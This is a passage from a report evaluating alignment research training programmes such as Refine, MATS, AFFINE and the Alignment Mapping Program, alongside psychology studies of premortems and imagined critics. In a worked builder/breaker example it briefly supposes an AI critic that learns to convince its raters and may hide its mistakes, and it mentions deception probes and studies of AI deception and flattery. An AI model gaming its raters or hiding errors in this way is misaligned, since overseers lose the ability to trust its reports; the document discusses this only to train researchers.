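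The count may also have come too early, since Shimi made it within weeks and an agenda may take years to develop. Leake has since co-founded Orthogonal, a non-profit research organisation based in Europe, and become its head of research. The organisation's main agenda, according to its launch announcement, *Orthogonal*, is a plan called QACI. The plan is to write down, in mathematics, a goal that would lead to a good world if a powerful AI pursued it, and then to design an AI that pursues whatever formal goal it receives. Leake and Persson worked out much of the mathematics together in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, and the organisation hoped to hire more researchers.

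This looks like level four, at least in form, because the agenda has an argument behind it and more than one person working on it. The approach may not be sound, and it is unclear how much Refine contributed, since nobody knows what Leake would have done without the programme. In a cohort this small, one disputed case can change the conclusion. Counting Leake as a success would raise the score to one in five, with a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to about 72%.

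Among the other participants, Linsefors has trained newcomers at AI Safety Camp, and Gietelink Oldenziel has posted announcements for Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment. Iliad's programmes put more weight on teaching and mathematical ability than Refine did. *Announcing: Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship* describes a month of teaching that can lead to a fellowship with individual mentoring. According to *Announcing: Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs*, Iliad will select applicants by their estimated mathematical strength, whereas Shimi had called mastery of mathematics a misguided requirement. Iliad's autumn fellowship runs from 7 September to 4 December 2026, about as long as Refine did.

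### Shimi's three explanations

Shimi blamed the failure on a lack of optimisation, by which he meant that Refine had not pushed hard enough towards its goal at any stage.

Shimi started with recruitment. Conjecture had advertised on websites, Slack groups and Discord servers for rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping communities that supply many of the field's newcomers. As a result, the applicants were alike in many ways, and there was no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. Shimi thought every training programme he knew had this problem. Even PIBBSS, which had recruited a more diverse group, struggled to attract social scientists.

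The application forms are enough to check whether the applicants were alike. But Shimi's explanation also assumes that a more varied group would have produced more original agendas. This is plausible, and Shimi already believed it when he designed the programme, but the cohort gave him no new evidence for it. All five participants came from a narrow pool, so there was no linguist, for example, to compare them with.

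His next explanation was selection. To produce conceptual researchers who can work on the problem by themselves straight after the programme, he now thought, organisers should push really hard for four traits:

- wanting to work on conceptual alignment as soon as possible
- tolerating the emotional and material difficulties of life as a self-employed researcher
- generating their own ideas
- being able to make mistakes and update

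Shimi said that most participants scored well on these traits, but that each had at least one to improve. This is weak evidence that the gaps caused the failure. All five participants had a gap and all five missed the target, so he had no successful participant to compare them with. He also drew up the list after he knew the result. Established researchers might well have gaps too, and Shimi would have needed to rate some of them on the same traits to find out.

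The traits also differ in kind. Wanting to start soon and coping with insecurity concern a person's motivation and circumstances, and a stipend can ease some of the material difficulties. Generating ideas and updating after mistakes are close to research judgement. A programme that selects hard for those two might get better results simply by admitting people who already have much of the ability it is supposed to teach.

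Shimi's last explanation was about how participants spent their time. They mostly discussed two of his own frameworks, "Unbounded Atomic Optimization" and "Epistemological Vigilance", and received feedback on their ideas. In hindsight, he would have begun by having them find as many flaws as possible in models of alignment, so that they understood the problem in detail. He would also have added a broad tour of existing research and explicit exercises, such as building a "treeory of change", his pun on theory of change. Participants did reach a deep understanding by the end, he said, but too late for the mentoring to benefit from it. He had spent much of his effort as a mentor translating their ideas into a form relevant to alignment.

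This explanation has the best support of the three because Shimi saw the effort go into translation and did not have to infer it from the final results. People who understood the problem sooner would plausibly have needed less of this help, but we can't tell from this cohort whether the time saved would have led to a new agenda. By Shimi's account, all five finished with a deep model of the problem but none had the kind of agenda he wanted, so understanding alone was not enough in the time available.

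Refine kept teaching short so that participants would not inherit other people's assumptions, and the proposed remedy, a tour of existing work, could bring those assumptions back. Asking participants to criticise each approach as they learn it might reduce this risk, and other organisers have since built exercises around similar ideas. AFFINE, a later seminar with thirty participants, postponed the search for new ideas. In its retrospective, *AFFINE*, one participant praises the chance to think deeply without having to produce anything immediately.

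Conjecture had no plans for another cohort, and it would have learned little from one more group of five anyway. Suppose better selection and teaching doubled each participant's chance of success from 10% to 20%. The chance of at least one success in the group would rise from 41% to 67%, so even with the improved programme, nobody would succeed a third of the time. Shimi could have learned more by comparing intermediate steps, such as how soon participants who did the early exercises and those who didn't noticed a serious flaw in their own proposals.

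### Doubts about the target

By November, Shimi also doubted that producing new agendas had been the right goal, because they are only a means to solving alignment. He now thought the hard part was working out what concretely needs to happen and what kind of person could do it. In his view, an organiser who trains others to invent agendas leaves that work to the next generation. He accepted that this could be sensible if there were plenty of time for the training to produce results, or if the organiser had no ideas about the hard part. But he expected little time and believed he had a promising angle, which his epistemology team at Conjecture was pursuing. He also thought he was worse at field-building than most field-builders he knew.

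Much of this is about how Shimi should spend his own time. It would be a good reason for him to stop even if Refine had succeeded, and it gives someone with different skills little reason not to try. Shimi also thought Refine was less needed than before. In reply to a comment on the retrospective, he explained that when he conceived Refine, most of the other programmes did not exist or were not well established, and people outside America had no in-person programme to join. He still expected MATS to miss people with very different backgrounds, though he thought PIBBSS might reach them.

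The more general part of his doubt is harder to reconcile with what he wrote in July, when he argued that nobody had a full solution and that progress would probably come from many partial attempts. If so, his team's attempt to work out what alignment needs is one more of those attempts, and it may be wrong like the others. The two positions differ on whether anyone can tell in advance what kind of research will matter. If someone can, it is wasteful to have newcomers search in all directions; otherwise, the variety is worthwhile even when most of the new agendas fail.

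Short timelines have led people to different conclusions about training researchers. Shimi gave them as a reason to leave the training to others. In a 2026 announcement posted by Gietelink Oldenziel, Iliad also started from short timelines but concluded that the field should bring people in as soon as possible, and it added three more fellowship cohorts before the end of the year.

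## Exercises meant to build self-criticism

After Refine, Shimi thought participants should have started by looking for flaws in ideas about alignment. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had tried this with about a dozen people at MATS the same summer. In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (9 September 2022), Wentworth estimated that most newcomers take about five years to get from a poor first idea to plausibly useful work. He thought they get there much faster if they look for problems with their own plans, and more slowly if they work on the technical details of a single approach. He said he had very limited data for these claims.

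### The same few first ideas

Wentworth guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help align AI, such as one that interprets another AI's internals or finds problems in another AI's plan. People who know fewer of the standard arguments suggest training on human feedback, or fixing problems as they appear until none are left. Newcomers who prefer theory tend to reinvent inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers what people want from their behaviour. Wentworth started with a variant of that.

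He raised this in answer to people who, like Linsefors, would give many newcomers a chance because nobody can tell in advance who will do outstanding work. As in venture capital, that only works if the bets differ. Imagine 100 newcomers, each with a different idea that has a 2% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If 75 of them have the same idea, there are only 26 different ideas and the chance falls to 41%. (The 2% is invented, but the chance falls in the same way for any small number.)

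Evan Hubinger commented under the post that the ideas were reasonable directions, but that each was an entire research topic rather than a proposal for solving alignment. Another commenter had come to the same view of their own early ideas, partly because someone at a conference had taken them through Wentworth's likely objections.

Later results support Hubinger's description. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a study of AI systems that proposed training methods and data to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark not used in training and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, so the study is weaker evidence about failures that nobody can measure yet. Still, a newcomer who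 dropped the topic in 2022 because an expert called it a bad idea would have missed a productive area.

### One idea through two rounds of objection

A newcomer might propose training an AI to find problems in another AI's plans by having people rate its criticisms and rewarding the ones they rate highly. But people can only reward criticisms they understand and believe, so the critic would learn to be convincing. It would get no reward for pointing out flaws its raters could not follow, which are the ones people most need help with.

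The newcomer could respond by proposing that researchers insert a known error into each of a set of sound plans and reward the critic for finding it, so that the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But because people came up with the errors, a high score would show only that the critic finds mistakes people can imagine. A more capable AI might make quite different mistakes, or hide them. The deception probe had a similar weakness, since it did well mainly on examples like those it was trained on.

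After two rounds, the newcomer has a better question, though no solution: how could anyone get examples of flaws that people would miss? The exercise counts as level-three practice and takes an afternoon.

In an exercise known in the field as builder/breaker, participants write down a plausible proposal, make it more concrete until a critical flaw appears, then patch it and repeat. *An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* gives written instructions for the exercise and describes it as a substitute for the experimental feedback that researchers cannot get on AI systems that do not exist yet.

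The author's example starts with an oracle, an AI that only makes predictions and never acts. The objection is that even if the oracle is safe, six months later a competitor could build an AI that does act, and the first company's caution would not have prevented a catastrophe. The revised proposal is to use the oracle to judge whether a rival's research programme would be catastrophic and to work out how to persuade the rival to stop. A commenter suggests that people who get stuck ask how a clever human would get round the proposal, then imagine that human with ten copies of themselves and ten times the speed.

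Builder/breaker gives people much faster feedback than an experiment, but the feedback is only an argument, and the argument may be wrong. One commenter on Wentworth's post worried that people reject ideas for not being guaranteed to work, when perhaps no idea is guaranteed to work. Wentworth replied that critics usually mean something stronger, which is that a plan that fails at the first surprise will almost certainly fail, because a new field is full of surprises. Newcomers often answer that the particular failure a critic describes is unlikely, and overlook the many similar ways the plan could fail.

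Quintin Pope, another commenter, thought the field dismissed ideas too quickly and often for the wrong reasons. He said nobody had given him a clear mechanism by which rewarding an AI for making people smile is bound to fail, though he agreed it probably would. Wentworth answered that nobody can prove such things in a field this young, and that most people should drop whatever looks unlikely to work and leave it to one or two others. That is sensible if people are good at telling which ideas are unlikely to work, but newcomers do these exercises because they lack that skill. Builder/breaker gives them much more practice at finding flaws than at deciding whether a flaw is fatal.

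### Shoulder advisors

Wentworth's trainees also practised building "shoulder advisors", mental models of particular people that are good enough to predict their objections when they are not in the room. They spent two days building a "shoulder John", with intensive feedback from Wentworth, and a third day modelling Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist about AI risk. The programme also included a version of builder/breaker called the Alignment Game Tree and arguments within small teams. Most trainees changed their problem or strategy several times.

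Wentworth's "very tentative and subjective impression" was that the programme had saved the typical participant about three years, because their project ideas seemed about as good as those of someone three years further on. The estimate is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because Wentworth judged the ideas himself after spending two days teaching participants to predict his objections. They would naturally bring him ideas with fewer of the faults he looks for, whether or not the ideas were better in other ways. He also had no comparison group, only his sense of what people are usually like after three years.

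He suggested a more objective measure in a reply to someone planning a shared house for new researchers. Organisers could count how often people switch projects, since a switch often follows a real change of mind. He warned that the measure would stop working if participants started aiming for it. A switch from a good idea to a bad one also counts as progress under this measure.

Wentworth thought the shoulder-advisor days required too many resources for most groups to copy, presumably because they take days of a senior researcher's time. He expected most of the other material to work with many more people.

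### The Alignment Mapping Program

*The Alignment Mapping Program*, a retrospective on a 2024 pilot, describes a version that needs fewer resources, in which participants build their shoulder advisors from a researcher's published work. AI Safety Collab's Program Development Group developed the eight-week curriculum, partly inspired by Wentworth and Shimi. It is for people who have finished an introductory course but are not ready for a fellowship such as MATS. The right-hand column of the table follows an invented participant who worries about deception.

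| Week | Task | What the participant might do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the risks from misaligned AI and group them into a diagram of problems and subproblems | Draws a branch for models that deceive their developers |
| 2 | Pick the most critical subproblems, sketch solutions and imagine how they could fail | Proposes a probe, then imagines it failing because its training examples contained no real deception |
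| 3 | Use the two maps to choose a personal route into the field | Decides to work on better examples, which suits a background in psychology |
| 4–7 | Study established researchers and compare their views with the maps | Asks what Chris Olah, who studies the internals of models, would change |
| 8 | Write a plan with projects, skills to learn and goals | Plans a two-month project to collect and label examples |

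Participants draw their own maps before they study anyone else's in detail, so they have a position to compare with Olah's or Paul Christiano's. The organisers call the resulting mental models "shoulder mentors". One participant objected that newcomers' first beliefs are raw and likely to change, so it makes little sense to hold them to their first problem and solution for the rest of the course. If Wentworth is right about first ideas, many participants will spend four weeks comparing experts' views with a map built around one of the usual suggestions.

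The organisers ran five cohorts, four online and one in Gothenburg, with about 25 participants in total. About 30% dropped out after the third week. Three of the five participants who answered a survey thought the programme should be a core recommended part of every AI safety researcher's path. The mapping weeks got very positive feedback. The weeks on established researchers went less well, and one participant suggested covering two researchers instead of four.

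None of these figures measures judgement. The dropout rate shows which weeks people disliked or found too demanding, and the survey shows what a fifth of the participants thought of the course. Those who left early were probably less likely to answer. Even if the five respondents were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of participants who felt the same way as the three would run from 15% to 95%. As at Refine, participants may also recommend a course whether or not it improved their ideas.

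The organisers could have got better evidence from the participants' maps and plans, which record their thinking in writing. Outside researchers could have rated problem maps from week one against redrawn ones from week eight without knowing which were which. The ratings might also have helped the participants, one of whom reported not knowing whether their homework was good enough.

For later rounds, the organisers proposed lighter reading, a five-week version, and either fewer researchers or more project work in the middle weeks. They also planned to supply detailed examples of maps and solution plans, because some people had found the exercises vague. The examples should help, but participants may copy them, which would defeat the purpose of starting from a blank page.

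### AFFINE's month without output

In 2026, AFFINE's organisers brought thirty people, most with a background in science or mathematics, to a month-long retreat without pressure to finish with a plan. They told participants not to work on anything empirical, or on anything they could make much progress on in a month. They believe nobody has yet stated the core problems of alignment satisfactorily. Programmes that demand results within months push newcomers to accept somebody else's statement of the problem and work within it. Participants were supposed to practise "frame-finding", which means looking for concepts that would let researchers state the problem properly.

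The organisers also argue that this skill is becoming more valuable. AI systems are improving fastest at well-specified problems with clearly checkable answers, such as coding and technical mathematics, so the organisers expect progress to depend increasingly on people who can find the right questions.

Visiting and resident mentors gave talks and advice, but participants did most of the teaching. They used an app to list topics they were willing to explain, and others could book a session with them. Good mentors are scarce, and the organisers thought that having a mentor discourages people from taking the initiative. They also thought that teaching makes people rework their own understanding. Someone who tries to explain why a proposal fails, and can't, has found a gap in what they know, though peers are less able to help if they all share the same misconception.

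Ellen and Shimi had both held back from evaluating people partly so that they would not feel watched, but participants at AFFINE felt watched anyway. At first they did not believe that nobody was judging their output, and they tried to please the organisers by guessing what the organisers secretly wanted. The organisers say they eventually solved this by stating the goal outright.

In a survey, participants gave AFFINE an average of 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend it and 8.6 for its effect on their model of the alignment problem, though a large effect could be a change for the worse. A month later, they were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people from the seminar. They rated its long-term effect on their productivity at 8, but a month is too soon to know much about a long-term effect. The organisers put little weight on these numbers. They wanted participants to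 think freely, without worrying about output, and believe they achieved this but admit they cannot measure it.

The seminar's organisers plan to start the next one with the hard problems and the obvious failings of current models of alignment, much as Shimi wished he had done, and to add workshops on builder/breaker. They also want to schedule fewer activities, because they think the most valuable thing participants did was stand around a whiteboard and think.

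### Tests of the premortem

The exercises in these programmes closely resemble the premortem, which psychologists have tested on ordinary plans. In the method described in *Performing a project premortem* (Klein, 2007), the leader tells the team that the project has failed spectacularly, and everyone privately writes down reasons why. They then read the reasons out in turn, and the project manager uses the list to improve the plan. Klein contrasts this with an ordinary review, where the team discusses what might go wrong instead of explaining a failure they assume has already happened.

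In *The premortem*, Collins calls the academic evidence for premortems thin and corrects a popular claim about it. In a 1989 experiment, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it had already happened, but the researchers did not check whether the reasons were good. Klein cited the experiment as showing that people became 30% better at correctly identifying reasons. The mistake persists in *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a health study that repeats the 30% as a gain in accuracy.

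The best-supported effect of a premortem is that it lowers confidence in a plan. Collins describes an experiment by Veinott and colleagues (2010) in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) gave 53 students a university's plan for dealing with a security breach. Those who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. The difference was large, at about 0.8 standard deviations. In a second experiment with 43 students, groups and individuals lost about the same amount of confidence, though a sample that small could easily miss a difference.

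Lowering people's confidence helps only if they are too confident. They often are, but a newcomer with a good idea and little experience may not be.

Gallop and Bischoff (2016) came closer to measuring judgement, according to Collins. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either the premortem or brainstorming. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new type of fuse to a torpedo. Senior academics scored the answers for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique a team had used. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored well on both, and they suggested better changes to the plan. They also found more of the unexpected problems that had arisen in the real project behind the scenario. This is a much better test than a confidence rating, because some of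 the answers could be checked against what had actually happened. But there were only about 20 teams, and all the participants were professionals working on a familiar kind of problem.

*Premortem light* (2016) tested a short version of the premortem on 48 members of Michigan Tech's officer training corps. Small teams tackled six unfamiliar field challenges, using the premortem for three and their usual planning for the other three. With the premortem, they made better plans, got stuck on one approach less often and made fewer errors, and the course took no longer overall.

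*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot in which 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Doing a premortem reduced participants' confidence, especially compared with imagining success, but it also led them to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck. They did no more to improve their results than participants who hadn't done one. A newcomer who does a premortem on the deception probe might likewise blame a shortage of computing power or a busy mentor before considering that the question was badly chosen. Builder/breaker should be less vulnerable because it directs attention to the proposal and requires a patch.

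Imagining failure may not be the main reason a premortem helps. *Tackling upcoming projects* (Schollaert, Mertens and colleagues, 2023) tested an "event preview" on 119 teams of three who had to solve as many puzzles as possible in a fixed time. Before starting, the teams that did the preview discussed what they expected, what they wanted to achieve, what could help, what could get in the way and what their plan was. Only the question about what could get in the way resembles a premortem. The study concluded that the preview showed promise for improving both performance and communication. The comparison teams did no preview, so the benefit may simply come from talking about a task before starting it.

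### Tests of imagining a critic

Psychologists have also tested something close to a shoulder advisor. *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates* reports five preregistered experiments with 6,425 adults. Participants estimated an unknown quantity, then estimated it again as someone they often disagree with, and the researchers averaged the two. Suppose the true answer is 100, and a person guesses 130 but thinks the other person would say 80. The average is 105, which is closer than either guess. In a follow-up described in Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your 'Inner Crowd'*, taking the perspective of a friend they usually agree with helped no more than guessing twice.

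The result is less secure than the sample size suggests. Other researchers reanalysed the data with a stricter statistical model and found no gain in accuracy. Three further preregistered experiments, with 2,884 people, offered the explanation that the technique helps with difficult questions but does harm with easy ones. The evidence for an older method is also disputed. According to The Psychologist, combining people's first and second estimates improved accuracy by 4.1% on average when they considered why the first might be wrong before making the second, compared with 0.3% when they just guessed again. Critics who used a different measure of accuracy concluded that the special instructions were unnecessary.

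Choosing a research question is difficult, which favours the technique. But these experiments used questions with numerical answers, and two research agendas can't be averaged the way numbers can.

They also tested people who were following instructions at the time, whereas a training programme has to build a habit that lasts. Early attempts to train people out of biases often improved their reasoning only in the subject they had practised, unless the training was long or they knew someone was testing them. More recent results are more encouraging. *Debiasing Decisions* describes two long-running experiments in which a single computer game or video produced medium to large reductions in several biases, including the tendency to look for evidence that confirms what one already believes. So a short exercise can probably change how people reason, at least on tests designed to detect those biases.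 It is less clear whether it would make a newcomer doubt a favourite project six months later.

### The risk of deference

Some researchers worry that these exercises teach newcomers to agree with their critics. In the discussion under Wentworth's post, Radford Neal imagined a newcomer who proposes one idea after another and hears each time why it will not work. The field may need someone who sees that one of those dismissals is mistaken, and a person used to accepting them is unlikely to notice. Neal thought it was easier to question a dismissal in a paper than one from a mentor in conversation.

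Wentworth replied that he did not train people that way. Outside the shoulder-advisor days, he gave little feedback on the content of participants' ideas because he did not want them to make a habit of deferring to him. He recommended doing the exercises with peers, whose judgement people question more readily. He had also chosen the idea of a shoulder advisor so that participants would keep his views separate from their own.

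Jan Kulveit doubted that people manage to keep them separate. He suspected that the field had already suffered from too many "shoulder Eliezers", which pushed people to think in a crude version of Yudkowsky's concepts. Wentworth answered with the example of a former participant with whom he had disagreed in several conversations. The participant replied that they had already predicted his objection using their mental model of him, and they still held their own view.

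This is some evidence against simple obedience, but Wentworth conceded that it was not quite direct, and it does not really answer Kulveit. Someone can reject all of Yudkowsky's conclusions and still describe the problem in his terms, without noticing the questions those terms leave out. The estimation experiments suggest another reason to keep the two views separate. The gain came from averaging a person's own guess with their imagined opponent's, so anyone who adopted the opponent's guess would lose it.

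*An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* tells people doing its builder/breaker exercise to put experts' opinions aside and rely on their own understanding. This protects their independence, but a newcomer working alone may not know enough to find the serious flaws in a proposal, so the author also recommends discussing proposals with others.

A commenter called GeneSmith extended the worry to the whole field. If experienced researchers share a mistaken belief, newcomers who have heard a plausible defence of it will find the mistake harder to spot. This would matter less if plenty of talented people learned about alignment some other way, but GeneSmith expected the most talented to compete for places on a prestigious programme. Wentworth's earlier answer to Neal satisfied GeneSmith, but it covers how one programme treats its participants. If most strong newcomers practise against the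 same two or three imaginary critics, they may well drop the same ideas for the same reasons, leaving the field's bets as alike as before. The Alignment Mapping Program's four weeks on different researchers would reduce that risk, but its participants drifted away during those weeks.

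## One-to-one mentoring and coaching: MATS

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, formerly ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) pairs each newcomer with an established researcher, and they meet for at least an hour a week. In the Alignment Mapping Program, newcomers instead imagine how such a researcher would respond to their plans. MATS has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021, and Ryan Kidd, one of its two executive directors, calls it the largest fellowship in AI safety.

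### How the programme works now

The current programme runs for ten weeks in Berkeley and London, from 28 September to 4 December 2026, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. MATS used to run two programmes a year with about 100 fellows in each. For 2026, Kidd wanted to add an autumn programme and expand the other two to 120 fellows each. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, part of an analysis of the programme's own data, reports about 120 fellows and 100 mentors per cohort. The next programme will run for 12 weeks from 19 January 2027 (MATS, 2026).

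MATS spends far more on each person than AI Safety Camp does. For summer 2026, MATS (2026) offered every fellow a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals and travel. The budgets in Arb's assessment of the camp amount to between $600 and $3,000 per participant, so the MATS stipend alone is at least five times as much.

Applicants first choose broad tracks, such as empirical research or policy, and then apply to streams within them. One or more mentors lead each stream and organise it around their own research agenda. MATS compares the process to applying to doctoral supervisors.

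Fellows normally work 40 hours a week, or 400 hours over ten weeks, and can count on about ten hours of meetings with a mentor in that time, though many get more. In winter 2023–24, fellows estimated how long their mentor spent communicating with them each week, and the median was two hours and the average three. Most fellows also have a weekly meeting with a research manager, a member of MATS staff who helps them plan the project and get it moving again when it stalls. Fellows traditionally submit a written research plan halfway through and present their work at the end.

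After the first ten or twelve weeks, fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS has recently accepted about 80% of those who applied, and about three-quarters of all fellows continue. MATS estimates that the extension makes up about 60% of fellows' total time in the programme, and expects them to work with high autonomy by the time it starts.

### Who chooses the question

Fellows who join a stream have already accepted its general direction. Within that direction, mentors give them very different amounts of choice, as these six streams from MATS's autumn programme show.

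| Stream | How the project is chosen | What the fellow decides |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks for defensive cybersecurity | Mentors assign the direction | How to carry it out, with "significant tactical freedom" |
| Science of scheming | Mentors set the high-level direction | Details of the experiments, in discussion with the mentors |
| Physical defences against engineered pathogens | Mentors offer a short list | Which project on the list suits them best |
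| Anthropic | Mentors pitch projects, and fellows may pitch their own | Which projects to try out in the first week, and which they prefer |
| Alignment Research Center, a non-profit working on mathematical explanations of neural networks | Mentor and fellow decide together, within the centre's research goals | Part of the choice |
| AI and biosecurity | The fellow chooses, if the mentor agrees | The question itself, including ideas the mentor has not considered |

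Fellows in the first two streams mostly practise levels one and two of independence, like team members at AI Safety Camp, though with a more experienced person to correct them. Those who pick from a list or pitches compare questions that a mentor has already thought about. This is useful practice, especially when they have a week to try several. But they don't have to come up with a question themselves, and they may never find out how the projects they turned down would have gone.

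In the last stream, the fellow proposes a project and the mentor can refuse it, so the fellow gets both practice at choosing projects and correction. The mentor wants to make sure the project is useful and viable, but gives strategic advice and will not help with engineering tasks such as debugging code. A newcomer who needs technical help might do better in a stream that gives fellows less choice of project.

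MATS's retrospective on summer 2023, when it had 60 fellows and 15 mentors, gives a rough idea of how common each arrangement was, which the 2026 examples don't. In a survey of fellows, about a quarter reported total creative control over their research direction, about a quarter picked a project from a list or were given one, and the other half were somewhere in between.

### What a mentor's question costs the fellow

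Suppose a fellow wants to build the deception probe from the worked example. A mentor who knows the subject might point out on the first day that nobody has enough examples of deception they can label with confidence, and suggest working on that problem instead. The fellow then avoids spending the summer on a detector that nobody can properly test. The mentor can also give faster and better advice because they have thought about the problem for a long time. The project will probably turn out better.

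But the mentor did the level-three work of noticing that the labels were the problem, and the fellow only practised acting on that diagnosis. After the fellowship, with no mentor to ask, the fellow may start by training another probe.

Fellows notice the benefit to their projects. After summer 2023, one fellow attributed 70% of the value of MATS to their mentor and thought they would otherwise have worked on "far less promising stuff". The fellow also said that the mentor had done a good job of passing on his ways of thinking about research. Fellows may learn judgement this way even when someone else chose their question. A mentor who explains which alternatives they rejected, and why, teaches more than one who only assigns the best option. Working on a good question may also help people recognise the next one, although one project gives them only one example.

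Too little direction also causes problems. In winter 2023–24, one fellow said that their mentor's distance was great for intellectual freedom, but that more involvement would have helped. Another had one mentor who wanted them to code and not think about the high-level questions, and a second who left the direction so open that the fellow felt mostly alone.

The conflict also affects how MATS should judge its results. In a discussion of the summer 2023 results, MATS staff said they expected to have more impact by developing researchers than through the research itself. They added that some mentors play down output and encourage fellows to change direction often, to develop better research taste. This fits Wentworth's suggestion of counting how often people switch projects. One reader agreed that developing researchers probably mattered more but, because it takes longer to evaluate, suggested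 looking at the quality of research produced during the programme. The reader warned that a fellow might do well on this measure because the mentor had handed over ready-made projects.

The next cohort seems to have changed direction less and concentrated more on output. In summer 2023, more fellows saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career at the end of the programme than at the start. In winter the number fell. MATS thought the winter fellows had concentrated more on publishable projects and spent less time repeatedly changing direction or on work they could not publish. They probably left with stronger publication records, but with less practice at dropping a project and choosing another. (The two cohorts also had different fellows and mostly different mentors, so other explanations are possible.)

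A fellow with an assigned project can still practise choosing questions on the side. At L Rudolf L's rate of ten ideas an hour, a mentor who spent 15 minutes of each weekly meeting on the fellow's own ideas could comment on about 25 of them in ten weeks. The fellow would need to write down a verdict on each idea before hearing the mentor's, or they would practise listening more than judging. This would take a quarter of the guaranteed mentoring time and teach the fellow only what the mentor thinks, but it would give them much more practice than choosing one project.

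MATS asked the same summer fellows how much control they had over their research direction and how much they had improved at steering their own research. Comparing the answers would be a first test of whether freedom helps, but a link would be hard to interpret because people who already have good judgement may seek out mentors who leave them alone.

### From confidential coaches to research managers

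Unlike AI Safety Camp and Refine, MATS evaluated its fellows during the programme. Mentors helped decide who continued to the extension, so a fellow might hide a problem from them. In summer 2023, fellows could also talk to five staff coaches, who did not share what they heard with mentors or anyone else who evaluated fellows. The coaches helped with choosing and planning projects, productivity, careers and communication with mentors.

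Of the 60 fellows, 49 had at least one coaching session, but ten people accounted for half the hours. Those who had used the service valued it at a median of $750 and an average of $3,705. One person valued it at $40,000, citing help with choosing a project among other things, and confirmed that the figure was not a typo. Of the fellows who left written comments, 28% mentioned career advice and 25% mentioned deciding which tasks to do first. Only 15% of those surveyed thought a mentor with enough time could have supplied nearly all of the coaching's value.

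MATS then began to doubt that strict confidentiality was worthwhile, because mentors would benefit from knowing how their fellows were doing. That autumn it tried a different system with one mentor, Ethan Perez. Every week, a staff member asked each of his fellows how the project was going, what was slowing it down, what computing they needed and whether they had any feedback for Perez, then sent him a summary. Perez said the summaries provided almost all the value of his own individual check-ins. MATS adopted this system, known as research management, for most of the next cohort.

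Mentors seem to have gained the most from the change. In winter 2023–24, the median mentor valued research management at $3,000 and the median fellow at $1,000, although mentors may simply put a higher price on their time. One mentor reported that the weekly summaries revealed small problems that would otherwise have surfaced much later, if at all. MATS also argued that fellows no longer had to worry about how asking for support would look, because everyone received it by default.

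The new system may still make it harder for fellows to say that they suspect their mentor's question is poor. They now have to raise this with somebody who reports to the mentor, while hoping that the mentor will endorse them for the extension. MATS planned to pass on information only with the fellow's consent, which should help, but fellows may find it awkward to refuse.

Perez's fellows were not routinely asked whether their project was worth doing. Some managers did raise the question with fellows that winter. One fellow said their manager had encouraged them to think about their theory of change, and another valued having a place to question the direction of their work. Such questions can make a fellow look for weak points in a plan, much as builder/breaker does.

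A manager may be less able to tell whether the answers are any good. MATS's current managers include a former software engineer and productivity coach, and a former data analyst for the Seattle Mariners baseball team who took part in AI Safety Camp. These backgrounds are sensible for keeping projects on track, but in winter 2023–24, 40% of the mentors who worked with a research manager suggested that the manager could use more research experience.

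In the summer survey, fellows who attributed less of the programme's value to their mentor were more likely to report getting better at developing a theory of change. MATS took this to mean that coaching and other activities outside the mentoring had taught the skill. Another explanation is that fellows with less involved mentors improved because they had to work out for themselves why their research mattered. In that case, the result would be evidence for letting fellows make more of the decisions themselves.

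### Writing down why the research matters

The research plan is the closest MATS comes to making fellows practise choosing a research question. In the 2023 version, fellows described a way that AI could cause harm, gave a theory of change for reducing that risk and proposed a project based on it. A fellow who planned to build a deception probe would have had to explain which deceptive systems it was meant to catch and who would use it.

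The timing limits what the exercise can do. Halfway through a ten-week programme, a fellow who discovers that the theory of change does not hold up has only five weeks to start again, and is under some pressure to find a better argument for the same project. If the mentor assigned the direction, the fellow has to justify somebody else's choice, and may learn a lot about the reasoning behind it but has less reason to ask whether another question would have been better.

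In summer 2023, MATS fellows who already had funding, or did not want to continue to the extension, sometimes neglected the plan. Some mentors encouraged them to give it low priority and get on with their research. This may have been good advice for finishing the project, but those fellows got less practice at the part that many of them found hardest. Graders deducted the most points for the descriptions of the threat and the theory of change.

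By winter, MATS had designed the plan around the Long-Term Future Fund's application form so that fellows could reuse it to apply for grants. At the start of that programme, 69% of fellows felt unconfident or very unconfident about submitting a grant proposal. By the end, 82% felt confident or very confident. A good application needs a clear argument for the research, which is close to what the exercise is supposed to teach. But the applicant also has to sound convinced, and a fellow practising self-criticism may need to be less convinced.

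### How fellows rated their own progress

At the end of summer 2023, MATS asked fellows how much they had improved. It divided research ability into depth, breadth and taste. Depth meant mainly technical skill in the fellow's own area. MATS defined taste much as this report defines research judgement, including knowing when to drop a line of research. It measured taste with two questions, one about revising a research direction independently and one about developing a theory of change.

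| Ability | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skills in the chosen research direction | No improvement compared with the summer they would otherwise have had | Significant improvement compared with that summer | 7.2 |
| Independently iterating on a research direction | No change | Significant increase | 7.0 |
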